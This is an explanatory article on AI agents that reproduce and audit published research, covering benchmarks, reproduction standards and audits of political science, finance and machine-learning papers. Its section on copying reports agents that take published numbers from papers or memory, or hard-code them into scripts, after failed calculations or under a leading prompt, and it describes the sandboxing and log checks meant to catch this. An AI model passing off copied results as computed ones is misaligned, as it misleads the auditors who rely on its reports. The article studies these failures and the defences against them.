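The two headline figures are far apart because an estimate can change a lot without changing sign or losing significance. The conversion to d uses the standard error, so calculating the standard error differently changes d even if the coefficient is identical. If the auditor of the tutoring study got the same coefficient of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.2, d would fall to 0.15 and the attempt would fail. The original authors had also supported every claim, so an agent that always answered "support" would have matched nearly all of them. The 80% therefore measures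 agreement with published papers and is little evidence of whether the agent would notice a false claim.

Some of the 180 studies also didn't test reproduction, because the original data were unavailable and Holtdirk and colleagues used data that other researchers had collected for a replication. Recovery was lower for these studies, as one would expect, since replications often find weaker effects than the original studies.

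More surprisingly, the methods section made almost no difference. The agent recovered 24% of effect sizes with the full paper, 24% without the methods section and 22% with only the abstract. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the model relies mainly on the claim and the structure of the dataset, and that further detail changes little once it has found one plausible way to connect them. This fits the instructions, which asked for a reasonable analysis, not necessarily the original one. Such an agent is closer to a new analyst than to someone checking the paper line by line. An auditor who wants a line-by-line check has to ask for it, as Kohler and colleagues did with their blank tables.

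There are human results for some of the same studies. In an earlier project, 507 analysts had reanalysed 100 published studies over several years, and 82 of these allow a comparison with Opus 4.7:

| Compared with the original paper | Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |

The agent's scores are higher here than in the full set because the original data were available for most of these studies. Its lead over the human analysts doesn't make it the better auditor, because an auditor that stays close to the paper will agree with it more often, even when the paper is wrong. The human analysts were free to choose their own specifications, while the agent's instructions may have kept it closer to the paper. Across the 82 studies, the agent's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the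 published ones and only 0.11 with the human analysts' average.

A few runs contained errors that any human reader would notice. In nine of them, the agent computed a rank-based test statistic of 15 from five observations but reported it as a z-score, which became an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations when converted. Holtdirk and colleagues had planned to inspect any effect above 10 standard deviations, so they found and removed these, but they would have missed a similar error that produced an effect of 0.6.

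### Rebuilding the dataset as well

In finance, authors often can't share their data because it comes from subscription databases, so the agent has to assemble the dataset before it can analyse anything. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, had Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 do this for 324 papers in November 2026. Each paper uses one of 13 natural experiments. These are events, such as a new state law or a trial of new trading rules, that affect some firms but not others, so researchers can compare the two groups.

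An agent first looked for the authors' materials and found data or code for only 20 of the papers, including data for 8. For the rest, agents rebuilt the dataset from the databases named in the paper, using the versions available in 2026, and checked it against the paper's sample rules and number of observations. Another agent then estimated the paper's main result. If the estimate differed from the published value by more than 10%, a further agent searched the data and code for errors. That agent was not allowed to try other specifications to get closer to the published value, because a match found that way would mean little.

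Gao and Xiao counted a result as reproduced if it had the published sign, a p-value of at most 0.10, and a size within 25% of the original (or a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation of the outcome). Their agents managed this for 128 of 305 results, or 42%. The authors' materials made a large difference:

| Available to the agents | Results reproduced |
|---|---|
| Authors' data or code | 15 of 18 (83%) |
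| Neither | 113 of 287 (39%) |
| All inputs from the original databases or the authors | 104 of 232 (45%) |
| A substitute for at least one data source | 24 of 73 (33%) |

The 83% figure is rough because the first row has only 18 papers. Authors who share their files may also be more careful in other ways, so the files may not explain the whole gap. But the failures suggest that much of the difficulty arises before the regression. Gao and Xiao could compare the number of observations with the published number in 163 failed reproductions, and the two differed by more than 1% in 141 of them. The agents had often analysed a different set of firms or years.

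Human teams run into the same problem. Brodeur and colleagues summed up the reproductions of articles from *Psychological Science* and found that reconstructing the data cleaning, exclusions and variables was often harder than running the final analysis.

It would be tempting to line up the results so far and conclude that agents do better in political science than in finance. The studies use such different standards, though, that one and the same attempt can pass or fail. Take the tutoring auditor's rebuilt coefficient of 1.5 (standard error 0.7), against the published 2.0:

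| Standard | The tutoring attempt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Within 15% (Miske and colleagues) | 25% too low | Fails |
| Letter grade (Kohler and colleagues) | 25% too low | C |
| Within 1.96 original standard errors (Kohler and colleagues) | 0.6 standard errors away | Passes |
| Cohen's d within 0.05 (Holtdirk and colleagues) | About 0.19 against 0.22 | Passes |
| Same sign, p at most 0.10, within 25% (Gao and Xiao) | p = 0.03, 25% too low | Just passes |

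An audit therefore needs to report the two numbers and the standard used to compare them, along with the verdict of "reproduced" or "not reproduced".

### Testing the claim on new data

So far the agents have worked almost entirely with the original authors' data, or tried to reassemble it. With new data, the result can legitimately differ from the published one, so agents need to be tested on different material that includes claims that fail. A benchmark in which every paper reproduces can't show whether an agent recognises such claims.

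Early benchmarks for rebuilding research include PaperBench and ReplicationBench, both from 2025. PaperBench asks agents to redo the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers from the text alone, and a language model grades the work against 8,316 separate requirements. ReplicationBench sets comparable tasks in astrophysics. In *ReplicatorBench*, Nguyen, Soós and colleagues (2026) criticise existing benchmarks for using only papers that are known to reproduce or replicate. As an alternative, they offer 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences that human teams had already tested on new data, using decision rules they registered in advance. Of these claims, 20 held up and 19 failed.

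That mix is realistic. Dolan (2026) reports in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* that a large replication project found similar success rates across economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

ReplicatorBench follows the work of the human teams in three stages. The agent first reads the paper, extracts the details of the claim, and searches the web for data to test it. It then writes a plan, prepares the software and runs the analysis. Finally, it states whether the result meets the decision rule, which usually requires a statistically significant effect at the 5% level in the same direction as the original. A language model scores most of the intermediate steps against the human teams' documents. For the final verdict, Nguyen and colleagues count how often the agent agreed with the human team.

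The stages are less connected than this suggests. So that an early mistake wouldn't spoil everything after it, Nguyen and colleagues gave the agent the human team's data for the second stage, whatever its own search had found. In the main test it also had working code, which it translated into Python. All four models date from 2024 or 2025:

| Model | Score for running the analysis (out of 100) | Correct verdicts out of 39 |
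|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.1 | 30 |
| o3 | 95.2 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 80.5 | 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.1 | 19 |

An agent that declared every claim replicated would have got 20 right. GPT-5 clearly beat that score, and GPT-5-mini did not. The four-claim gap between GPT-5 and o3 is too small to rank them with confidence.

GPT-5 and o3 did almost everything right when they ran the analysis but still disagreed with the human team on 9 and 13 of the claims, respectively. Nguyen and colleagues attribute such disagreements to misread output, departures from the plan and small differences in the new code. For example, translating the code into Python made it more likely to run but sometimes changed the numerical results. When GPT-5 had the data but no code, it spent more time exploring the data first and so wrote better plans, but its verdicts matched the human verdicts less often.

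The search for data went worst. Suitable data was available on the web for 19 of the studies. For 12 of these, GPT-5 found at least one of the sources that the human team had used, and for 3 it found all of them. Only about 7% of the links it returned were on the human team's list. For o3-deep-research, a version of o3 designed for long web searches, the figure was about 25%, but it found all the sources for only 2 studies. These scores may be a little too low, because the grading gives no credit for suitable datasets that the human team didn't use.

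For another 19 claims, the original study was an experiment, and the human teams had to run a new one. An agent can plan the new experiment and analyse the results, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it could collect the data.

The human verdicts aren't certain either. A replication can miss a real effect by chance, and the same result can count as a success under one criterion and a failure under another. Agreement with the human team shows that an agent applied the chosen rule to the chosen data as the team did, but not whether the claim is true.

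### Waiting for later years

New data is easier to get in finance because the databases behind many papers grow every year. An agent that can rebuild a result from these databases can extend the analysis to years after the original study ended. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Muravyev that did this. A language-model pipeline reconstructed the main results of 1,328 articles from three finance journals, using the underlying databases instead of replication packages, and then re-estimated 1,005 of them on later data.

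Later data is valuable to an auditor because the original authors couldn't have adjusted their analysis to fit it. But an effect can disappear in later data for several reasons. It may never have existed, the market may have changed, or investors may have removed the pattern by trading on it once the paper was out. There may also be too few later years to detect an effect of the original size. Before trying to separate these explanations, the auditor has to know that the rebuilt analysis gives the published result in the original years. If it doesn't, a failure in the later years could just mean that the agent is testing something else.

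The auditor also has to decide what counts as a fair test before looking at the outcome. Quantpedia's *Guardrails Make the Researcher* describes an agent that retested nine published patterns in stock returns. People chose the papers and the data, and fixed the main rules in advance, including the assumed trading costs and the original and later periods, the later one starting in 2023. The data ran from 1998 to 2025 and covered about 30,000 active shares and 31,000 that had left the market. The test needs the second group because a dataset of surviving companies leaves out most of those that went bankrupt, which would make a strategy of buying cheap, troubled shares look far more profitable than it was. An agent could run the test correctly on such a dataset and still wrongly report that the finding had held up.

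## When an agent copies the published answer instead of computing it

Suppose an agent asked to rerun the invented tutoring study reports a coefficient of 2.0, as published. The match supports the paper only if the agent got the number by running the regression on the data. An agent that copied 2.0 from the paper's results table would report it even if the data gave 1.1.

A little arithmetic shows how much copying weakens the evidence. Assume that an honest agent gets the published number 90% of the time when a result is reproducible and 5% of the time when it isn't. A match is then 18 times as likely for a reproducible result as for an irreproducible one. Now assume that whenever its own calculation gives a different number, the agent copies the published one half the time. The chances of a match become

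reproducible result: 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95

irreproducible result: 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525

and a match is only 1.8 times as likely for the reproducible result. The auditor sees more matches and learns much less from each one.

An agent can get a published number by remembering it from training, looking up the paper if the files reveal its title or authors, or reading it in the task materials, usually the paper itself.

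### Titles and authors' names

CORE-Bench leaves titles and authors' names in its packages. Alizadeh and colleagues ran two agents on its 28 social science papers (54 questions), first with these details and then without them:

| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6), details visible | Claude Code, details removed | Codex CLI (GPT-5.3-Codex), details visible | Codex CLI, details removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
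| Questions answered correctly | 100% | 88.9% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Papers with every question correct | 100% | 81.0% | 100% | 69.0% |
| Questions without an answer | 0% | 1.2% | 0% | 16.7% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that tests with visible names do not separate finding an answer from reproducing it. Their standard setup blocks web search, so some of the advantage may have come from memory rather than lookup.

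Most of Codex's loss, however, came from missing answers. When it did answer, it was right 92% of the time (76.5 / 83.3), about as often as Claude Code (90%). Copying would explain the missing answers if Codex had previously supplied answers for code it couldn't run. But removing names from files and folders can also break a script or delete useful documentation. The researchers updated the scripts to match any renamed files when they built their own benchmark, which reduces the risk of broken scripts. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so someone would have to check the records of the first test to see whether Codex had run the code.

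Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to search the files of the 54 anonymised papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench for clues and guess each paper's title, authors, journal and year. Claude Code got all four right for 6 of the 54 papers (11.1%), and Codex for none. Claude Code nearly always offered a title, but about three-quarters of its titles were wrong. It did best on the year (48.1%), which is probably the easiest of the four to infer from the data. Codex answered "NA" for the authors, journal and year of 92.6% of the papers, so it scored zero partly because it usually declined to guess.

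Claude Code answered 93.4% of the benchmark's questions correctly. Even if it had recalled every answer for the six papers it identified, those answers would cover only about a ninth of the questions. This is good evidence against widespread recognition of the papers, but it doesn't rule out that Claude Code sometimes recalled a number from a distinctive variable name without recalling the title.

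### What the models remember

To test memory more directly, Holtdirk and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the reference and main claim of each of their 180 studies, without any data, and asked whether it knew the paper and what the test statistic was. The model reported knowing 14 papers. None of the effect sizes it recalled was within 0.20 of the published one.

The prompt told the model not to guess, so the test may have missed vague memories. Holtdirk and colleagues also warn that a model can benefit from having seen a study even if it doesn't remember the result. It may understand the claim better, for example, or write more suitable code.

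Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built *ReplicationBench*, a benchmark of 111 tasks from 20 astrophysics papers. In one test, they took away the tools for running code and required a best guess for every task. The seven models, all from 2025, were right between 1.8% and 8.3% of the time. These rates are low, but some are large compared with the same models' scores when they could run code. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 8.3% by guessing and 16% with its tools. The tasks o3 could guess may also have been ones it could compute, and a model that knows the physics can guess a plausible value without having seen the paper, so the comparison doesn't show that half of o3's score came from memory.

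Another approach is to compare papers published before and after a model's training data ends. An agent that relies heavily on memory should do worse on the later papers. Alizadeh and colleagues found no such drop. Claude Code answered 93.3% of the questions correctly for papers published up to April 2025 and 96.2% for later ones. Codex scored 62.9% for papers published up to its May 2024 cutoff and 62.5% for later ones. Kohler and colleagues tried the same comparison with ten papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before August 2025 and five after. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 both did slightly better on the newer papers.

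These comparisons could easily miss a moderate effect. Only eight of the 54 papers in SocSci-Repro-Bench appeared after April 2025. They have about 33 questions in total, roughly four per paper, so a single answer changes the score by three points. The margin of error is at least 7 points in either direction, and wider in practice because answers about the same paper tend to be right or wrong together. This test probably wouldn't have detected a five-point increase from memory in the score on older papers. A comparison with five papers on each side of the cutoff can detect only a very large difference.

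The publication date is also an imperfect dividing line. Economists often circulate working papers for years before publication, so a model's training data may include an early version of a "new" paper. To address this, Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their comparison using preprint dates and found a similar pattern. Newer packages may also run more easily on current software, which could hide an advantage from memory on older ones.

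Kohler and colleagues add that remembered results would be hard to use in their test, because the agent would have to turn them into working Python code. An agent therefore probably could not reconstruct a whole paper from memory, but it could still type a single remembered coefficient into a script.

Agents can probably recall contested findings more easily than results from the papers in these tests. Newspapers, blogs and later papers have repeated Reinhart and Rogoff's −0.1% and Herndon and colleagues' 2.2% many times. A model asked to audit "Growth in a Time of Debt" can probably give both numbers and describe the spreadsheet error without opening a file. If it reports that error, a reader can't tell whether it would have found a similar one in an obscure paper.

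### When the paper comes with the task

Auditors have good reason to give the agent the paper, because it explains the sample, the variables and the purpose of each script. They can tell the agent not to copy the results, and this seems to work with some models. When Holtdirk and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 the full paper with that instruction, it matched the published effect size barely more often than when it had only the abstract. The researchers also read the model's reasoning and found no sign of copying.

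Other models did copy published answers. Ye and colleagues blanked the relevant numbers in each astrophysics paper for their main test, then repeated the test with the numbers visible. They told the agent that falling back on the paper's values was cheating and that it should return "None" if it couldn't compute a result.

| Model | Correct by guessing, no code | Correct with numbers blanked | Correct with numbers visible |
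|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8.1% | 19% | 46% |
| o3 | 8.3% | 16% | 24% |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 14% | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.0% | 15% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.0% | 22% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.4% | 19% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 1.8% | 18% | 16% |

Sonnet 3.7's score more than doubled, while GPT-5 and the two newer Claude models gained nothing. The last column comes from a single run, so differences of two or three points mean little. Ye and colleagues observed that agents often copied after failing the calculation several times. Copying at that point is especially harmful in an audit because it hides the failure that the audit should report.

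SocSci-Repro-Bench shows that newer agents can also copy the published answer. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their test with the original paper added to each anonymised package. Claude Code's score rose from 93.4% to 94.5% and Codex's from 62.1% to 65.4%. Codex also left fewer questions unanswered (12.2%, down from 17.8%), perhaps because the paper helped it work out which files to use and in what order.

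Copying would go unnoticed on most questions. The benchmark includes only results that match the published ones, so an answer taken from the paper counts as correct. The exceptions are the ten impossible questions, where the right answer is "No Data" even if the paper reports a number.

Without the papers, both agents recognised all ten impossible questions. With the papers, Claude Code was right on these questions only 63.3% of the time and Codex 90%. Claude Code's overall score still rose slightly because its score on the other 211 questions rose by more, from about 93% to 96%. Some of that gain may come from a better understanding of the package and some from copying, but the scores can't separate the two.

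### A prompt that asked for a close match

In a further test, Alizadeh and colleagues supplied the paper and also added a leading prompt. Speaking as the project's principal investigator, it asked the agent to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the original paper's. Each agent faced the ten impossible questions three times in each condition, which makes 30 attempts:

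| What the agent received | Claude Code (Opus 4.6), correct "No Data" answers | Codex CLI (GPT-5.3-Codex), correct "No Data" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 30 of 30 (100%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Code, data and paper | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Code, data, paper and leading prompt | 21 of 30 (70%) | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Alizadeh and colleagues report that the leading prompt reduced Claude Code's score from 100% to 70% and Codex's from 90% to 60%. They measure Claude Code's drop from the test without the paper and Codex's from the test with it. Since the leading prompt always came with the paper, its own effect is the difference between the last two rows. By that comparison, Codex fell from 27 correct answers to 18, while Claude Code went from 19 to 21, so the paper alone is enough to explain Claude Code's whole loss.

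Even Codex's drop is uncertain. If all 30 attempts were independent, chance would produce a difference this large only about 1.5% of the time. But an agent that makes up an answer to a question once is likely to do so again. If its three attempts at each question always had the same result, the comparison would be between 9 and 6 correct answers out of 10, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. The actual probability is somewhere between these two figures.

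Codex's other results make it more plausible that the leading prompt had a real effect. With the paper but no leading prompt, Codex left 12.2% of all questions unanswered. With the prompt, it left only 0.5% unanswered, and its overall score rose from 65.4% to 74.1%. The prompt seems to have made Codex keep going until it had an answer, which helped when an answer existed but did harm when none did. Alizadeh and colleagues describe both agents filling the gaps with numbers from the paper. An auditor who looked only at the overall score would have thought the leading prompt was an improvement.

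### Keeping the answer from the agent

The most direct protection is to remove the published numbers before the agent starts. Kohler and colleagues blanked their tables, then checked the table descriptions for remaining numerals. Ye and colleagues had a language model rewrite each paper, passage by passage, with placeholders in place of the relevant numbers. They then had a model search the rewritten paper for numbers that had been missed. The whole process cost less than $5 a paper. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) presents a benchmark in which agents rewrite deleted parts of a study's code, and it also removes all numerical results from the text.

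Blanking the published number also keeps an agent from trying different samples and controls until the regression returns that number. This is subtler than copying because every number in the agent's output would still come from the data. Gao and Xiao forbade their agents to search in this way. The auditor does need the published number later to measure and explain any mismatch, but a separate program or agent can do that once the first has finished. Blanking doesn't remove what a model remembers from training.

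The auditor also has to keep the agent away from other copies of the answer. Kohler and colleagues confined each agent to its own folder, but the paper and the original code were on the same computer, so they had to check that the agents obeyed the restriction. A program searched the record of each run for file paths and web addresses and marked the forbidden ones. GPT-5.4-mini then checked the records for violations the program might have missed. It raised too many false alarms, so the researchers inspected the serious cases themselves. They repeated any run where an agent had broken the rules.

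Alizadeh and colleagues blocked web searches and common download commands in the agents' settings. A list of banned commands can miss other ways to download a page, such as a Python script, so the program Kohler and colleagues used also looked for the usual Python library for downloading pages.

Another check is to look for results that the agent typed directly into its code. In the tutoring study, the script should fit the regression and print the coefficient it finds. An agent that copies the published answer might instead write a script that loads the data, fits the regression and then prints "2.0" whatever the result. The output can look the same as a real computation's, but anyone who traces the number back through the script will find that it doesn't depend on the data.

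Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini read all the scripts in this way. It classified 293 runs as clean and 42, or about one in eight, as not clean. On a scale from 1 (an E) to 5 (an A), the clean runs averaged 3.03 and the others 2.55, so typed-in numbers evidently didn't raise the average grade. These agents couldn't see the published results, so they may have been filling gaps after a failed calculation, in which case the numbers would usually be wrong. Agents that can see the results would probably get higher grades by typing them in, so the check is more important when the auditor supplies the paper.

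An auditor can test for copying without reading the code by giving the agent an impossible task, such as asking for a result that depends on a data file deleted from the agent's copy of the package. An agent that returns the published value must have taken it from somewhere else. The task shouldn't offer "No Data" as a possible answer, as the questions in SocSci-Repro-Bench do. The auditor could also change a number in the agent's copy of the paper, say from 2.0 to 2.6, and see whether 2.6 appears in the results.

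## Telling a wrong finding from a missing file or an agent's mistake

An agent that computes its own answers will sometimes get a different number from the published one, or no number at all. A serious error in the study can cause either result, but in audits so far the cause has much more often been a missing file, a broken script or a mistake by the agent. The auditor has to find the cause of a mismatch before counting it against a finding.

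### Seven causes and the evidence for each

The slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* sort failed reproductions into four groups: the authors described the method too vaguely, the paper differs from the code, the files don't work, or the run doesn't support the claim. An audit of a contested finding needs finer categories because a difference between paper and code, for example, can be a typo or can overturn the result.

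| Cause | Evidence that identifies it | What it means for the finding |
|---|---|---|
| No package | The journal, the public repositories and the authors' websites have no files | Almost nothing |
| Restricted data | The authors name an outside owner of the data, and the script stops at a file that isn't in the package | Nothing until someone with access runs the code |
| Software fault | An error message, and the published number once the auditor repairs the setup without touching the analysis | Nothing |
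| Vague methods | The text allows several readings, and one of them gives the published number | Nothing, unless the other readings are just as sensible and give a different answer |
| Agent's mistake | The agent's code departs from the paper or the plan, and correcting it gives the published number | Nothing |
| Typing error in the paper | The authors' code gives a different number, which fits the other numbers in the paper | Usually little |
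| Error that changes the finding | The fault is in the authors' data or code, and correcting it alone changes the conclusion | Counts against it |

When the replication package is missing, the data are restricted or the software fails, the auditor often has no number to compare with the published one. To test for any other cause, the auditor corrects one suspected fault, leaves everything else unchanged and reruns the analysis. If the gap between the published and reproduced results closes, that fault was the cause. Herndon and colleagues worked this way when they recalculated growth with the spreadsheet error, the excluded years and the country weights, separately and together.

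In the invented tutoring study, the coefficient is 2.0 and its standard error is 0.8. Suppose the results table had instead shown a coefficient of 2.9 with a p-value of 0.012. A coefficient of 2.9 would have a p-value of about 0.0003, while 2.0 fits the printed one. If the script also returns 2.0, someone almost certainly mistyped a digit. Now suppose the table shows 2.0 and the script returns the same number, but only because it scores absent pupils as zero. When the auditor removes those pupils and changes nothing else, the coefficient drops to 0.4. This error changes the finding, and comparing the script's output with the published number would not have revealed it.

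The auditor needs evidence for each correction other than the number it produces, such as a README that names an older version of R. A language model's label for the cause of a failed reproduction isn't enough, since such labels were often doubtful in Kohler and colleagues' study.

### An audit of 384 political science papers

In *Scaling Reproducibility*, Xu and Yang (2026) recorded how many papers failed and why. They identified 3,464 quantitative papers published in three leading political science journals between 2010 and 2025, and drew eight per journal per year, 384 in total.

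In their system, a language model, Anthropic's Claude, directs the work by assigning tasks, interpreting error messages and choosing among recovery steps that the researchers defined in advance. Fixed programs do everything that produces a number, from preparing the data to estimating the models. The same version of these programs, given the same files, always returns the same results. Claude therefore can't miscalculate a coefficient or type a published one into the output, although the fixed programs can still contain mistakes. When a new kind of failure recurs, the researchers add a general rule for it to the next version.

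For each paper, the system finds the link to the package, downloads it, fixes folder paths, installs missing software, and runs all of the authors' code, logging every regression. It extracts the coefficients from the regression tables in the main text and compares them with the log. A paper that doesn't fully reproduce goes through up to three rounds of repair before it gets a final verdict. The median time for papers that reached the running stage was under ten minutes.

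The system counts a coefficient from the code as a match only if it equals the published one after being rounded to the number of decimal places in the paper. For the tutoring coefficient of 2.0, 1.96 would match because it rounds to 2.0, but 1.94 would not. Miske and colleagues would have accepted anything from 1.7 to 2.3 as approximately reproduced. The system pairs each published coefficient with a single coefficient from the code, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match.

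Xu and Yang call a paper fully reproducible only if every coefficient matches. It is largely reproducible if more than 80% match, partially reproducible if 50–80% do, and otherwise not reproducible. The 384 papers dropped out as follows:

| Stage | Papers that dropped out | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | – | 384 |
| No replication package | 109 | 275 |
| Restricted or inaccessible data | 24 | 251 |
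| Below fully reproducible | 14 | 237 |

Of the papers the system could test, 94.4% (237 / 251) were fully reproducible. The figure for the whole sample is 62%, but 133 (109 + 24) of the 147 failures are papers whose results the system could not test. Reporting that 38% of political science papers fail to reproduce would therefore be misleading, because it would present an archive problem as a problem with the findings.

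The trend over time fits this explanation. The journals adopted their transparency policies in 2015 or 2016. The share of papers that were fully reproducible, weighted to represent all 3,464, rose from 29.6% before the policies to 79.8% afterwards. Most of the failures before the policies were papers without a package.

A package can also disappear after publication. In a second test, Xu and Yang returned to 67 papers whose main estimates an earlier project had verified by hand. The packages for 12 of them were no longer online. When Xu and Yang supplied copies they had kept, the system reproduced the estimates from all 12.

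Even the 14 papers that fell short after testing contain little evidence of wrong numbers. By the researchers' own classification, seven had missing data or code, some data that required permission to use, or a file that the software couldn't open. In four, the system couldn't reconstruct how the authors got from their models to the numbers in the table. In one, it couldn't tell whether the code's output belonged to the main table or the appendix, and in another, old Stata code crashed after producing valid estimates. In the last paper, the code ran but gave coefficients different from the published ones. Xu and Yang don't establish which version is right, so the cause could be a typing error, a later edit to the code or something more serious.

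The system's repairs reduced the number of failures. In ten packages, it fixed or worked around faults such as missing Stata commands, outdated syntax and a misnamed column. Nine of the ten papers then reproduced fully. If the system had stopped at the first error message, the reproduction rate among testable papers would have been 228 out of 251, or 91%.

### Four missing numbers in a study of vote buying

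One paper shows how an auditor can trace a failure to its cause. In 2017 the political scientist M. R. Rueda published a study of how vote buying in Colombia relates to the size of polling stations. Polling station size isn't random, so Rueda used the maximum size set by the election authorities as an instrumental variable, meaning an outside influence on actual size that should affect vote buying only through that size.

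Xu and Yang's system ran the 25 Stata scripts in Rueda's package and looked for the 35 coefficients in the paper's regression tables. It matched 31, or 88.6%. Every coefficient matched in three of the five tables. Of the other two tables, one had no matches among its three coefficients, and the other had four matches among its five.

All four missing coefficients depend on final_LAPOP.dta, a file of opinion survey responses. The survey's owners restrict access to the data, so Rueda couldn't include the file in the public package. Every regression that doesn't use the file matches exactly. An error in the main dataset or a faulty Stata installation would probably have affected those results too.

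The verdict for Rueda's paper was "largely reproducible". It would have been the same if the code had run to the end and produced four wrong coefficients, which would have been much more troubling. A more useful report would list 31 coefficients as matching, none as differing, and four as untested. Someone with access to the survey could then complete the check by running four regressions.

### What a match on rounded coefficients leaves out

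The rule covers only point estimates in the main regression tables, not figures, descriptive tables or simulations. It also excludes standard errors, because authors report them inconsistently and some depend on random draws. If the tutoring script returned a coefficient of 2.0 with a standard error of 1.2 instead of 0.8, the coefficient would still match, but its ratio to the standard error would fall from 2.5 to 1.7 and the effect would no longer be statistically significant.

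Some matches may be accidents. Suppose a paper reports coefficients to two decimal places, all between −1 and 1, so that there are 201 possible values. If the code also produces 100 unrelated coefficients spread evenly over this range, the chance that at least one of them equals a given wrong value is

1 − (200 / 201)¹⁰⁰ = 0.39

or 39%. An auditor can guard against this by also comparing variable names and sample sizes. People reviewed the failures in Xu and Yang's audit, which makes a false failure more likely to come to light than a false match.

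A coefficient that matches the published one can also be fragile. The system reproduced all eight of Rueda's main instrumental-variable estimates, but leaving out a single municipality can change one of them by as much as 65%.

The 94.4% figure also comes from favourable material. The system didn't look for public data that authors had left out of their packages, and it didn't handle very long computations. All three journals now check packages before publication, so someone had already tested many of the recent ones.

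### A much lower score for machine-learning papers

In July 2026 SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, audited papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and got a far bleaker result. Its system, SAI Review, downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper's claims. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, describes SAI as a research-review company, so SAI has a commercial interest in showing that papers need such review.

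SAI examined all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation, out of 23,918 submissions. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), 104 of the papers had public code and SAI completed 105 reproductions. SAI reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only 8. 机器之心 counts these papers out of the 105 completed reproductions, while 程's article counts them out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims.

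The study also reports that 58 of the 92 papers could not be reproduced. That figure includes every paper except the 34 that passed the 40% mark, so a paper with a third of its claims confirmed counts as not reproduced.

SAI reproduced 28–30% of the median paper's claims. That score counts a claim as not reproduced even if SAI never ran the experiment, stopped it early or lacked the hardware for it. Leaving out those claims gives the share of tested claims that were reproduced, and raises the median to 42–50%. For example, if a hypothetical paper has ten claims, of which three match, four don't and three are never tested, it scores 3 / 10 = 30% in the first calculation and 3 / 7 = 43% in the second.

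Cost explains why some experiments didn't run. SAI estimated from Google's public cloud prices that repeating all of a paper's experiments would cost a median of about $8,900. The estimate was above $100,000 for 17 papers and nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive one. Most of the regressions in the political science audit would run on a laptop.

The other causes include code that wouldn't run and packages that lacked files, had incomplete instructions or relied on broken software. Four papers depended on AI models that their providers had since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly. In other cases the code ran but gave different results. Neither article gives a count for each cause or an estimate of how often SAI's agent was at fault, so we can't tell from the audit how many of the papers are wrong.

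Two of SAI's examples deserve different verdicts. One paper lists as a main advantage that its method trains only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but in the released model 6.31% were trained, about eight times as many. This error undermines a central claim if the authors tested the released model, but not if they uploaded the wrong version, in which case they could settle the matter by releasing the right one. The other paper reports reliability scores from an AI judge but includes neither the judge nor a script to compute the scores. Those scores are unverified, but nothing suggests that they are wrong.

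*Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, an independent study by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, found similar problems at another conference. They had an agent compare 100 randomly chosen papers with their code. Authors had released code for 87. The agent could find the code behind every result it traced for only 8% of papers. Most of the discrepancies were incomplete code or differences between the paper's description and the code. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of the agent's findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect, so most of the gaps are real rather than files the agent overlooked.

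### When many teams audit the same conference

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and the paper-discussion site alphaXiv ran an open challenge on the same conference from 15 July to 2 August 2026. Participants directed coding agents at ICML papers and published a logbook of each attempt. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports 1,221 participants and 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers. The automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers reproduced fully. It found at least one claim that a team had falsified or that was contested in 23% of the papers.

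These figures aren't directly comparable to SAI's, because one verified claim is a much lower threshold than 40% of claims. The challenge is more useful where several teams tried the same paper, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. When one team verifies a claim and another falsifies it, at least one of them has made a mistake or tested something different, and the paper's authors may have done nothing wrong.

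Hugging Face's challenge let participants replace an expensive commercial model with a comparable open one and still count the attempt as a full reproduction, as long as they documented the change and the original model wasn't the paper's own contribution. This kept costs down, but a mismatch with the paper's results could then come from the new model. The challenge also offered a prize for the best falsification, which gave participants some reason to report one. An automated judge checked the published logbooks (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, 2026).

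Several falsifications held up. Teams found a flawed theorem, a formula that differed between paper and code, and a test whose scores were distorted by filler symbols added to make texts equally long. According to Abid, authors confirmed several results and began corrections. Reviewers also found that some reported falsifications were wrong.

A verdict of "falsified" doesn't always mean that a finding is wrong. One entrant's *Falsification logbook* gives that verdict to all six claims from a paper on reasoning in language models, although the entrant only recalculated figures from the paper's own tables. One claim was that performance falls by 45% as problems become more complex. The entrant calculated a fall of 26 percentage points, or 35%. If that is right, the paper's number needs correcting, but performance still falls steeply.

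### Mistakes without an error message

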